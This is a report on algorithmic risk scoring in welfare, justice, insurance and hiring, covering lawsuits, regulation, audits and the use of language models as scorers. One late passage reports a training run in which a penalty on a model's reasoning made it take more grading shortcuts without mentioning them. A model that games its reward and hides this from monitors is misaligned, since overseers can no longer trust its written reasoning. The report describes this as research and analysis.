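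The release also complicated the case. The claimants had sued over the 2018 version, which CNAF had now replaced and whose code they still hadn't seen in January 2026. So they asked the court, as a fallback, to strike down the scoring from January 2026 onwards. The new version may make little difference, since single parents' share of the top 5 per cent fell only from 43 to 40 per cent for months with pre-filled forms, and did not fall for earlier months.

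The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026. In April, *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (Défenseur des droits, 2026) left CNAF's score out of its analysis because the case was still pending. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

### Rules in force and rules still to come

The EU AI Act instead sets rules for whole types of system, in principle before anyone is harmed. Its bans have applied since February 2025. One covers systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. A table that used only nationality, neighbourhood and Burgess's "social types" would presumably be illegal. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, so scores based mainly on criminal records are probably still allowed. The Act also bans social scoring that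 leads to penalties unrelated or disproportionate to a person's behaviour or characteristics.

The EU AI Act treats other uses as high-risk but legal, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits or must repay them, pricing life and health insurance, and assessing the risk of reoffending. Car and home insurance are not on the list. Builders of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and life and health insurers will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027. Public authorities must make older systems comply by August 2030, twenty years after CNAF began scoring households, or sooner if the design changes significantly.

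The Act would also miss some of the worst cases, such as MiDAS and Robodebt, because it doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR does, because it applies to automated decisions whatever the method. It is debatable whether CNAF's score is high-risk under the Act, since it selects people for checks and doesn't itself decide whether they are eligible.

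| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on automated decisions and right to an explanation | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act duties for benefits, life and health insurance and reoffending scores | Adopted, postponed to December 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Repealed before it took effect |
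| Colorado's 2026 replacement | Adopted, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024. It required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to assess the systems' effects every year. The state delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, as Government Technology reported. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court, and in May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

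Colorado's new AI law drops the earlier act's duty of care and yearly assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies will still have to keep records and disclose their use of automated tools in important decisions. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new law to the 1970 law on credit reports and notes that it reaches further into financial services and health care than the act it replaced. The new law also stops companies from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims.

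Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so people get no new way to sue for compensation. Enforcement may also start late. LawFuel reports that a court order has suspended it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI need not file until the state has finished writing the detailed rules. The loss of the yearly assessment probably matters more, because customers will get explanations of their own cases but companies no longer have to look for patterns across groups.

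### Whether lawsuits come too late

Litigation came too late in most of these cases. Even the fastest correction, in Michigan, took almost two years, during which the state wrongly accused more than 30,000 people. An agency can also replace a model before a court rules on it. Lawsuits don't reliably deter agencies from adopting similar systems, either. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) reports that the French employment agency has tested a score for targeting checks on 7,000 files and could extend it to more than six million people. The agency ran this test while the CNAF case was pending.

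Lawsuits have a mixed record of forcing agencies to disclose what they are doing, although the opposing view holds that they do this and also make the next agency more careful. The Dutch state lost its case without revealing SyRI's model, Loomis never saw the COMPAS formula, and it took a Royal Commission to uncover the legal warnings about Robodebt. CNAF published its code during a lawsuit, but no court had ordered it to.

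In April the ombudsman reported on scores used by the French health insurance, pension and farmers' welfare funds. Several of the inputs were protected characteristics such as age and sex, yet none of these funds could say which groups its score targeted. CNAF was the only social security fund the ombudsman questioned that could. CNAF is large and had set up an ethics committee, so the lawsuit may not be the whole reason. But the SCHUFA ruling, which concerned a German loan, evidently made CNAF more careful. According to its minutes, the working group discussed the ruling and the risk of litigation at length, and recommended publishing more about the model and counting its effects by nationality and disability.

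Courts have acted most decisively when the legal question was simple. The Australian government had no power to raise debts from averaged income, nobody outside the Dutch state could inspect SyRI, and European insurers openly used sex. Loomis and the French claimants asked judges to decide whether a formula was accurate or fair, which is much harder. There are too few cases to be sure of the pattern, but it suggests that a law requiring agencies to publish error rates by group would make later lawsuits quicker.

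Agencies could also stop using a score and still choose people unfairly. In November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) filed another suit, this time over the agreements that let police ask family benefits offices to check particular people.

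## What audits and published measurements have achieved

France's family benefits agency scored households for 14 years before anybody sued, and few of those households can have known they had a score. An audit can start without a complaint from anyone harmed. In an audit, a system's owner or outsiders examine its data, errors and effects. The tests for lawsuits also apply to audits: whether the harm stopped, how soon, with what compensation, and whether the next system was better.

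### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs outcome data for each group to calculate its error rates. The code shows which inputs drive a score and which might be proxies. Somebody also has to check a sample of the people the score did not flag, to find out what it misses. The auditor needs the power to publish as well, because an owner who dislikes a private report can ignore it.

Few outside auditors get all of this. A system's owner usually decides what data to hand over, and often trims or anonymises it to protect privacy. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health coverage. The auditor received totals only, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Comparing rates between groups is one of the simplest audit tasks, but trimming and anonymising the individual records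 could still make the results unreliable.

A small sample can also make an audit inconclusive. Suppose a score wrongly flags 30 per cent of innocent people in one group and 20 per cent in another. With 2,000 innocent people from each group, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is under 3 points. With 100 from each, it is about 12 points, and an auditor would have to report that there may be no gap.

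Totals are safer to share than individual records. An agency can add a little random noise to each cell of a confusion matrix, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. The noise can be small because one person changes a cell by only one. An error of five hardly matters in a cell of 800, but it matters a great deal in a cell of ten. The auditor is also limited to studying the groups for which the agency made a table.

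Some system owners refuse to give auditors any access. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that Amnesty International could not get access to a system that links people's records in the Indian state of Telangana, and published its method instead. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered technical examinations of a facial recognition system that the law restricted to a list of fugitives. The experts found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list, and the system was ruled unconstitutional.

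### The Rotterdam and DUO audits

Dutch law lets a municipal audit office examine the city's documents without a court order and publish what it finds. In April 2021 Rotterdam's audit office warned that the city's welfare model could produce biased results even without using nationality, since facts such as a person's command of Dutch could stand in for it. It also found that residents couldn't tell whether an algorithm had selected them. The city stopped using the model later that year.

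The model had run for about four years when the city suspended it, and the city paid no compensation to the people it had investigated. The audit office's report was probably not the only reason for the suspension. The Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal three months before the report, so any city with a similar score had reason to worry. The office had warned of bias but had not measured it, and outsiders did not test the model's scores until Lighthouse Reports obtained the code.

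The audit of DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, included measurements. Students who lived away from their parents got a larger grant, and some others claimed it falsely. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO scored more than 350,000 students from 0 to 180 to help staff decide whom to investigate. Fixed rules assigned the points based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got more points, and a score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

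DUO had no records of ethnicity, so Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied totals by country of birth and origin, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, used these totals to show that the rules disproportionately affected students with a non-European migration background.

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could have found this without any demographic data. Their program repeatedly splits students into clusters to find those with unusually high or low shares of high-risk ratings. It found three clusters among 214,599 students from 2014. The team used the official totals only after this step, to estimate the background of the students in each cluster.

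| Typical students in the cluster | Number | Rated high-risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational, near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If background made no further difference within each cluster, these figures imply that about 28 per cent of students with a non-European background were rated high-risk, compared with 18 per cent of other students.

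The result is less impressive than it looks because the program had only the three facts that DUO's rules used, so it largely reproduced the rules. Anyone who had read them already knew that vocational students living near home got more points. The method would be more useful on a model with hundreds of inputs. Even then, somebody would have to find out who is in the worst-treated cluster, which in this case required the official statistics. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts. They compared only how often students got a high-risk rating, because staff had manually reviewed just 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the two years studied.

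Journalists reported in June 2023 that nearly all the accused students whom lawyers had represented had a migration background, and DUO dropped the profile that summer. The audit did not stop the scoring, but the measurements made the discrimination hard to dispute. In 2024 the education minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. The announcement came more than ten years after the scoring began, but most of Robodebt's victims waited much longer after that scheme was exposed to be paid.

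### PATTERN's yearly reviews

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US attorney general to validate PATTERN, the federal prison score, every year and publish the result. The attorney general must also look for unwarranted differences in reoffending between demographic groups with the same rating, so Congress in effect chose calibration as the fairness measure.

Prisoners earn time credits by taking part in programmes, but generally only those rated minimum or low risk can use the credits to leave prison earlier. A wrong rating can therefore keep someone in prison months longer.

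The Justice Department published the first version of the tool in July 2019 and invited comments. Critics objected that some inputs reflected policing and wealth, and in January 2020 the department removed two of them: age at first arrest and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily. A review published in December 2021 found worse problems. NPR reported that about 14,000 people were in the wrong risk category, and that the tool overpredicted general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners.

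In 2022 the department introduced a corrected version and moved the cutoffs for the general score. It estimated that 36 per cent more Black men and 26 per cent more Hispanic men could qualify as minimum or low risk. This improvement came within three years of the first version, but it did not compensate people who had already lost time.

Moving the cutoffs didn't fix the score itself. Suppose that, among prisoners with 40 points, 45 per cent of Black prisoners and 50 per cent of white prisoners are rearrested. A new cutoff may put all of them in the low category, but the same gap can still exist among prisoners just above the cutoff. The review published in 2024 still found overprediction. Yearly reviews keep such a fault from being forgotten, but they can't force anyone to fix it.

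### How Britain's benefits department came to publish

No law required Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to publish fairness results for its Universal Credit advances model. In July 2022, the National Audit Office mentioned a trial of the model in its report on DWP's accounts. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* called the mention the first confirmation that DWP was using machine learning to detect fraud.

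UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* covers a later report by the auditors and describes pilots of similar models for undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing. The pilots were part of a £70 million analytics programme that DWP hoped would save about £6.1 billion by 2030–31.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". According to the Public Law Project, the department replied by promising to publish its fairness analyses in its 2023–24 accounts. The accounts included only the analyses' conclusion that there were no immediate concerns. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* says the department withheld the details for fear of helping fraudsters. Computer Weekly reported that the charity then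 obtained an 11-page internal analysis through a freedom of information request. DWP published a full assessment in July 2025, three years after the first confirmation, and wrote to the committee about it the next day, according to the committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Department for Work and Pensions* (2025).

DWP still keeps much about the model secret. Trendall found that the department left information out of 17 fields of the model's official transparency record, including how much data the model uses and who shares it. People can appeal if they are refused information under the Freedom of Information Act, but they can't appeal omissions from the transparency records. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the department went to court to protect details of the model's data risks, treats even coding languages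 as sensitive, and now withholds some facts it once disclosed.

DWP's argument about fraudsters is somewhat persuasive for the inputs and weights, which could help someone design a claim that avoids a flag. It is much weaker for totals, because knowing how many honest people aged 55 to 65 the model referred wouldn't help a fraudster. Showing the evidence privately to a watchdog doesn't help the public much either. The authority that protects EU citizens' rights visited DWP, saw classified material and closed its inquiry, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

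In response to the harm, DWP promised to retrain the model and kept using it. Complaints led to a change that probably mattered more to claimants. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that, after feedback from claimants and politicians, the department stopped routinely suspending claims that its fraud model flagged.

#### The live test of 2026

Targeted Case Reviews may affect more people. DWP uses them to check whether existing Universal Credit claimants are getting the right amount (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). Claimants have to send in documents, and Big Brother Watch expects more than two million of them to face a review by the end of the decade.

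In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" to choose these cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, a discussion among welfare advisers, describes heavily redacted impact assessments for automation that already existed and quotes a warning that a "risk-based system" suggests cases. Both accounts could be true if that system followed fixed rules and gave nobody a score.

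IBTimes UK reported that by November 2026 DWP was testing an AI model to identify claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The department had promised the Public Accounts Committee that it would test new models before rolling them out more widely. The earlier disclosures will have improved something if the department publishes error rates by group, including for claims the model rated low-risk, before it expands the test.

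### Insurance rate review

American insurance regulators have powers that most auditors lack. Insurers in many states must file their rates and the data behind them, and in some states they can't use a new rate until the regulator approves it. In those states, the regulator can block a harmful rate before anyone pays it, so nobody has to be compensated for it later.

In 2013 Allstate filed a plan in Maryland for moving car insurance customers to new prices, and the regulator rejected it as discriminatory. Because the filing was public, journalists at The Markup could later work out how the plan would have treated more than 90,000 customers. They found it would have allowed the steepest increases for people who already paid the most.

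The weakness of rate review is the legal standard it applies. State laws typically forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". The last phrase usually means a price difference that expected costs do not justify, so Prudential's 1881 prices would have passed that test.

Colorado tried to close this gap with a 2021 law that bars insurers from using outside data, algorithms or models that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or other protected characteristics. This law is separate from the state's general AI law. The regulator began with life insurers, which since November 2023 have had to document how they govern and test their models. In 2025 the regulator extended similar rules to car and health insurers.

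A draft rule from 2023 shows what the numerical testing of life insurance might look like. Few insurers record race, so they would estimate it from names and addresses. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white one to live in a certain district. A customer with that name and address then has a 75 per cent chance of being Black. The insurer would have to investigate further if approval rates differed significantly between groups by at least 5 percentage points, or premiums by at least 5 per cent. (The credit scores in the Federal Trade Commission's car insurance study raised Black customers' average predicted risk by 10 per cent, so a similar rule for car insurance might well catch them.)

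So far the law has mostly produced paperwork. Insurers report to the regulator, not to the public, and no published figures seem to show that the law has changed anyone's premium.

### New York's missing audits and an unreleased one

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, but American employment guidance treats a ratio under four-fifths as a warning sign, and DWP uses a version of the same rule to decide which of its disparities are "notable".

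Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in early 2024. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Publishing a bad ratio may also invite a discrimination lawsuit, so not publishing is often safer for the employer.

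The city relied largely on complaints to enforce the law, but rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored them. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City staff reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

Like the employers in New York, the owners of a Latin American child-welfare score chose whether to publish their audit. Galdon Clavell's firm, Eticas, audited the score for the responsible ministry at the prompting of the international institution that had funded it. The auditors had broad access to the data and delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard described the findings six years later without naming the country.

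The model uses 280 variables and data on 3.9 million children. Its builders tested five possible target outcomes and chose the one the model could predict best, which was entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family. Officials nonetheless described the score as a measure of the child's vulnerability. The model also scored children aged 16 and 17, although the builders had left that age group out of the training data.

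The builders advertised an AUC of 0.94, but only about 3 in every 1,000 children are separated from their families, or 300 in 100,000. The system suggests alerts for the riskiest 5 per cent, which is 5,000 of those 100,000 children. This group includes 219 of the 300 children who are separated (73 per cent), so the system misses 81, and fewer than one flagged child in twenty is later separated. A caseworker who knew only the AUC would probably place far too much trust in both an alert and the absence of one.

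The auditors recommended telling caseworkers what the model predicts and how much it misses. Nobody outside the ministry can tell whether it followed this recommendation, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume the system is still scoring children.

### What the effective audits had in common

| System | Who set the audit in motion | Public findings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam welfare model | Independent audit office | Yes | City stopped using it |
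| DUO student grants | Agency, after press reports | Yes | Apology and €61 million |
| PATTERN | Congress, every year | Yes | Corrections and new cutoffs |
| DWP advances model | DWP, under pressure from MPs | Partly | Promise to retrain |
| New York hiring tools | Each employer | Rarely | No known change |
| Child-welfare score | Funder and ministry | No | Unknown |

In the three cases with clear results, the findings became public and elected politicians could demand an answer from whoever ran the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard emphasise publication most, and want development funders to make funding conditional on independent audits. They run an audit organisation, so they would benefit. But publication alone doesn't seem to be enough. Their organisation published an audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital tool. The audit found that the tool underestimated the risk for women aged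 18 to 39, but their account lists only the recommendations and doesn't mention any changes to the tool.

Data access doesn't explain why owners responded differently to these audits either. The child-welfare auditors had better access than Algorithm Audit, which worked with rounded totals. Better access lets auditors find more, but the owner's response seems to depend more on who else reads the report.

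Six cases are too few to prove this. All three of the clear results came from public bodies in rich democracies, and two came from the Netherlands around the time of the childcare scandal, when ministers and mayors were unusually sensitive to the subject. New York's law covers private employers, which don't answer to a city council. The record also has a selective labels problem, because unreleased audits usually stay unknown, whether their owners ignored them or fixed everything. New York could provide better evidence fairly cheaply if the city, instead of each employer, decided which tools need an audit and published the results.

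## What changes when a language model does the scoring

COMPAS, PATTERN and Rotterdam's welfare model each had a builder who chose a target outcome and fitted the score to past cases. A general-purpose language model, such as GPT or Claude, is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. An official can give it a person's file and ask for a rating from 1 to 10. It will return a number even if nobody has chosen a target outcome, listed the characteristics that count or labelled any past cases.

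### A rating without a target outcome

PATTERN's target may be poor, but anyone can look it up. If a caseworker asks a language model how risky a claimant is, the answer could refer to the risk of fraud, honest mistakes or missed appointments. A misspecified goal is then hard to detect, because the agency has no written target to compare with what it wants.

A precise question only partly solves this. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, asked three language models whether each of 1,000 Broward County defendants would commit another crime within two years. The researchers could only check the answers against arrests, so they couldn't tell whether the models predicted crime better than COMPAS.

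Language models also write the code for ordinary actuarial scores, and they often pick the wrong target to predict. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems including child-welfare screening. A child-welfare agency wants to know how likely a child is to come to harm if it does nothing, but its records include many children whom it helped. Suppose that of 100 similar children, the agency helped 80, of whom 8 came to harm, and left 20 alone, of whom 8 also came to harm. A score trained on all 100 would put the risk at 16 per cent, but the risk without help is 40 per cent. One remedy is to train only on the children who got no help, which works if the children who were helped would otherwise have come to harm at the same rate.

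When the request gave only the task and a description of the data, the six older models never made this correction for child welfare, and the five newer ones made it in 23 per cent of their answers. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 per cent of answers got it right. In 57 per cent of the newer models' child-welfare answers to the bare request, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not correct it. An analyst who read both carefully would notice the mismatch, but many may not. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 per cent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been told, at random, to favour.

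### Free text and other people's cases

Burgess reduced each man to 21 entries, but a language model can read the whole file, and some of what predicts behaviour may appear only in the text. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used AI to measure features of written exchanges in a low-security correctional facility, and these measures helped predict reoffending where the facility's other data were of little use. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a language model's predictions explained nothing about reoffending beyond the standard facts on record, which themselves predicted very little. Any gain seems to come from new information in the text rather than from what the model learned about crime in training.

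Nobody can simply delete race from a language model's inputs, because a name, a school or a caseworker's remark may reveal it. The model's written reasoning sometimes uses race openly. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) prints two chains of reasoning from a COMPAS case. In one, the model rated the defendant low-risk because of his age and short record. In the other, it counted being a young Black man against him and rated him high-risk.

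The model learned from other people's text, so it starts outside the agency's feedback loop. The shortage of young people in Rotterdam's training data, for instance, wouldn't affect a model that was not trained on that data. But the agency can't count how many cases of each kind the model learned from, or check how accurately the text described them. The feedback loop also returns once the agency trains the model on its own past decisions.

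### Base rates and wording

Burgess could give the parole board a violation rate for each score because he had counted past cases, but a language model's answer isn't based on such a count. Among the Broward defendants in Mallari's study, 47.6 per cent were rearrested. All three language models predicted reoffending for a larger share, while COMPAS and lay people predicted close to the actual share. The best models were almost as accurate as COMPAS, but only when the description included the defendant's race. The models date from 2024 and the Broward records had been public since 2016, so the training data may have included some of the outcomes.

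*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models often rank people by risk reasonably well but get the size of the risk wrong. The typical gap between the predicted risk and the actual frequency was 24 percentage points for one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and 17 for another, Llama-3.1-8b. Newer models may do better, but an agency would have to check, because nobody fitted them to its cases.

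Burgess's method would base the percentages on recorded outcomes. An agency could have the model rate several hundred closed cases and count the outcomes at each rating. If 12 of the 80 people rated 7 had an overpayment, a rating of 7 would mean a 15 per cent chance of an overpayment. This would turn the rating into an actuarial score, with a target outcome and a base rate, but it would also bring back the old problems with labels.

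The count holds only for one version of the model and one wording of the request. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research with language models, cites a finding that trivial changes, such as relabelling the answer options, can make models change their answers more than 70 per cent of the time. The rating scale may also matter, so a 7 out of 10 may not become a 70 out of 100. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tests this by changing only the scale. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which examines language models as judges, warns that identical requests can get different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Because its answers can vary in these ways, a language model is somewhere between a mechanical table and a clinician in Meehl's terms.

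### Paired applications and other tests

Testing a judge for bias by changing one trait in a case and asking again is difficult, because the judge would remember the case. Researchers who tested 108 large American firms for racial discrimination had to send them about 83,000 fictitious job applications. With a language model, the same kind of test takes only computing time.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took 6,006 real American job postings and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each of 14 models then answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. A second set of pairs differed in sex. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points. A positive number favours white or male applicants,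 and an asterisk marks a gap too large to put down to chance.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Near zero | −5.80* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The 2023 model favoured white applicants by slightly more than the human recruiters had (1.6 points). No later model significantly favoured white applicants, and nine of the 13 significantly favoured Black applicants. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train their models after the first stage caused the reversal, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. If an employer audited its screening in 2023 and later switched to a newer model, the bias could now run in the opposite direction from the one the audit accurately reported.

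A small average gap can also hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black applicants by 3.01 percentage points, but it treated the two applicants differently in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15 per cent. Only the applicant with the Black name got the interview in about 2,180 of those pairs, and only the applicant with the white name did in about 1,460.

Some of those differences may be noise. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), another CV study, checks for this by also scoring unchanged CVs in several independent runs. If the answer changes for 5 per cent of unchanged CVs and 6 per cent of CVs with a new name, the name accounts for only about one percentage point.

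The older tests mostly carry over:

| Test | With a language model |
|---|---|
| Outcomes by group | Works unchanged, since it needs only the decisions |
| Hit rates | Works once the agency has chosen an outcome to count |
| Control samples | Works if reviewers see neither the rating nor the model's reasons |
| Paired applications | Much cheaper, but needs repeat runs of unchanged applications |
| Calibration | Needs repeating for each new version or wording |
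| Reading the inputs and weights | Reveals little, even if the owner allows it |

### Seven stages in Barcelona

A paired test examines only the model, but a job applicant also has to get past several people. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited every stage at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The agency searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform. The vendor keeps its matching method secret, so it may or may not use a language model.

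An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns it into keywords and filters. TalentClue returns a list of profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer chooses. Bias could enter at almost any of these points. The vacancy may require more experience than the job needs. The available filters include sex and age, and nobody records which ones an analyst used. Analysts have no written criteria for the shortlist, and employers don't systematically report whom they hired or why.

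For full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0 per cent of women and 11.9 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.76. In real estate and architecture, women were 27 per cent of the matched candidates and 14.6 per cent of the shortlist, so a matched woman was less than half as likely as a matched man to be shortlisted. An audit of the totals would not have found these gaps, because women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those recorded as hired.

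Small differences at each stage can compound into a large one. If women pass each of three stages at 90 per cent of the men's rate, every stage meets the four-fifths standard, but the final ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, which is below the required 0.8. Software used at one of these stages would still pass an audit that examined only that stage.

The audit can't show how much of the gap came from TalentClue, the analysts or the candidates, because the data contain no qualifications or work experience. The records also include nobody over 55, a group that makes up 15.6 per cent of the local labour force, but someone may have removed them when preparing the data. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates halved over the same period, but that alone would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so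 something else must have changed too.

### Who answers for screening software

Barcelona Activa couldn't inspect the software it relied on. American courts are now considering whether the vendor of such software can be liable for discrimination. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose screening tools many large employers use. The plaintiffs allege that the tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and people over 40.

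In July 2024, the court let the case against Workday continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, as the law firm Seyfarth explains. Workday is not the employer, and the court ruled that it is not an employment agency either. The age claims later got conditional approval to proceed as a nationwide group action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

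In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because it allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let a claim proceed that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in work history. Nobody has yet proved discrimination.

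Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. SCHUFA used much the same defence for its credit scores in Europe, and lost. If Workday loses too, vendors will have a strong reason to test how their products treat different groups, and they are better placed to do it than employers who can't see inside the software. If a vendor builds on another company's language model, that company is a third possible defendant, and this case doesn't settle whether it would be liable.

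### Stated reasons and a lesson from AI training

Workday also says its software looks only at job qualifications. When the software is a language model, people can try to check such a claim by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers. An accident at Google suggests that penalising any mention of race in that reasoning during training could backfire.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high mark without doing the task properly) also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety card. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2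 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. This was one small run, not part of any released model, but in a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

Google wanted fewer shortcuts, but its penalty partly measured talk about shortcuts, and it was the talk that declined. A score trained on arrests has a similarly badly chosen target, since it can get better at predicting arrests without getting better at predicting crime. The parallel fails because COMPAS couldn't improve its results by making arrests less visible, whereas Google's model wrote the text that the penalty graded. Google could also detect shortcuts in the model's solutions, but a parole board has no second record of undetected crime. Wisconsin's rule that judges must give reasons other than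 the COMPAS score is a closer match, since it may change what judges write without changing the sentences they impose.

### Consistency and second looks

In Kentucky, differences between judges accounted for most of the racial difference in the effect of the bail law. A single model with a fixed prompt would apply much the same standard in every county, and averaging several runs would remove some of the remaining noise. But any bias in the model would then affect every county too.

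Insurance claims test whether a model can apply complicated rules to documents. *InsClaimBench* (2026) gave six models claims to decide. They were right about whether to pay in 74 to 80 per cent of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48 to 73 per cent. Medical claims were the hardest, with 65 to 74 per cent of payment decisions correct. That is too many mistakes for a system that refuses people money. The scores are also hard to judge without a simple comparison. If three-quarters of claims deserve payment, paying every claim would give the right decision 75 per cent of the time.

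The same error rate could be good enough for finding wrongly refused claims. Suppose an insurer has refused 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and a model judges both kinds correctly 80 per cent of the time. It would flag 80 of the wrong refusals and 180 of the right ones. Staff who reread those 260 files would find 80 mistakes, compared with about 26 in 260 files chosen at random. A false alarm takes a few minutes of staff time, and nobody loses a payment because of it. Benefits agencies could do the same with refused applications. The main obstacle may be that insurers and agencies save money on claims they wrongly refuse, so they have little reason to look for them.
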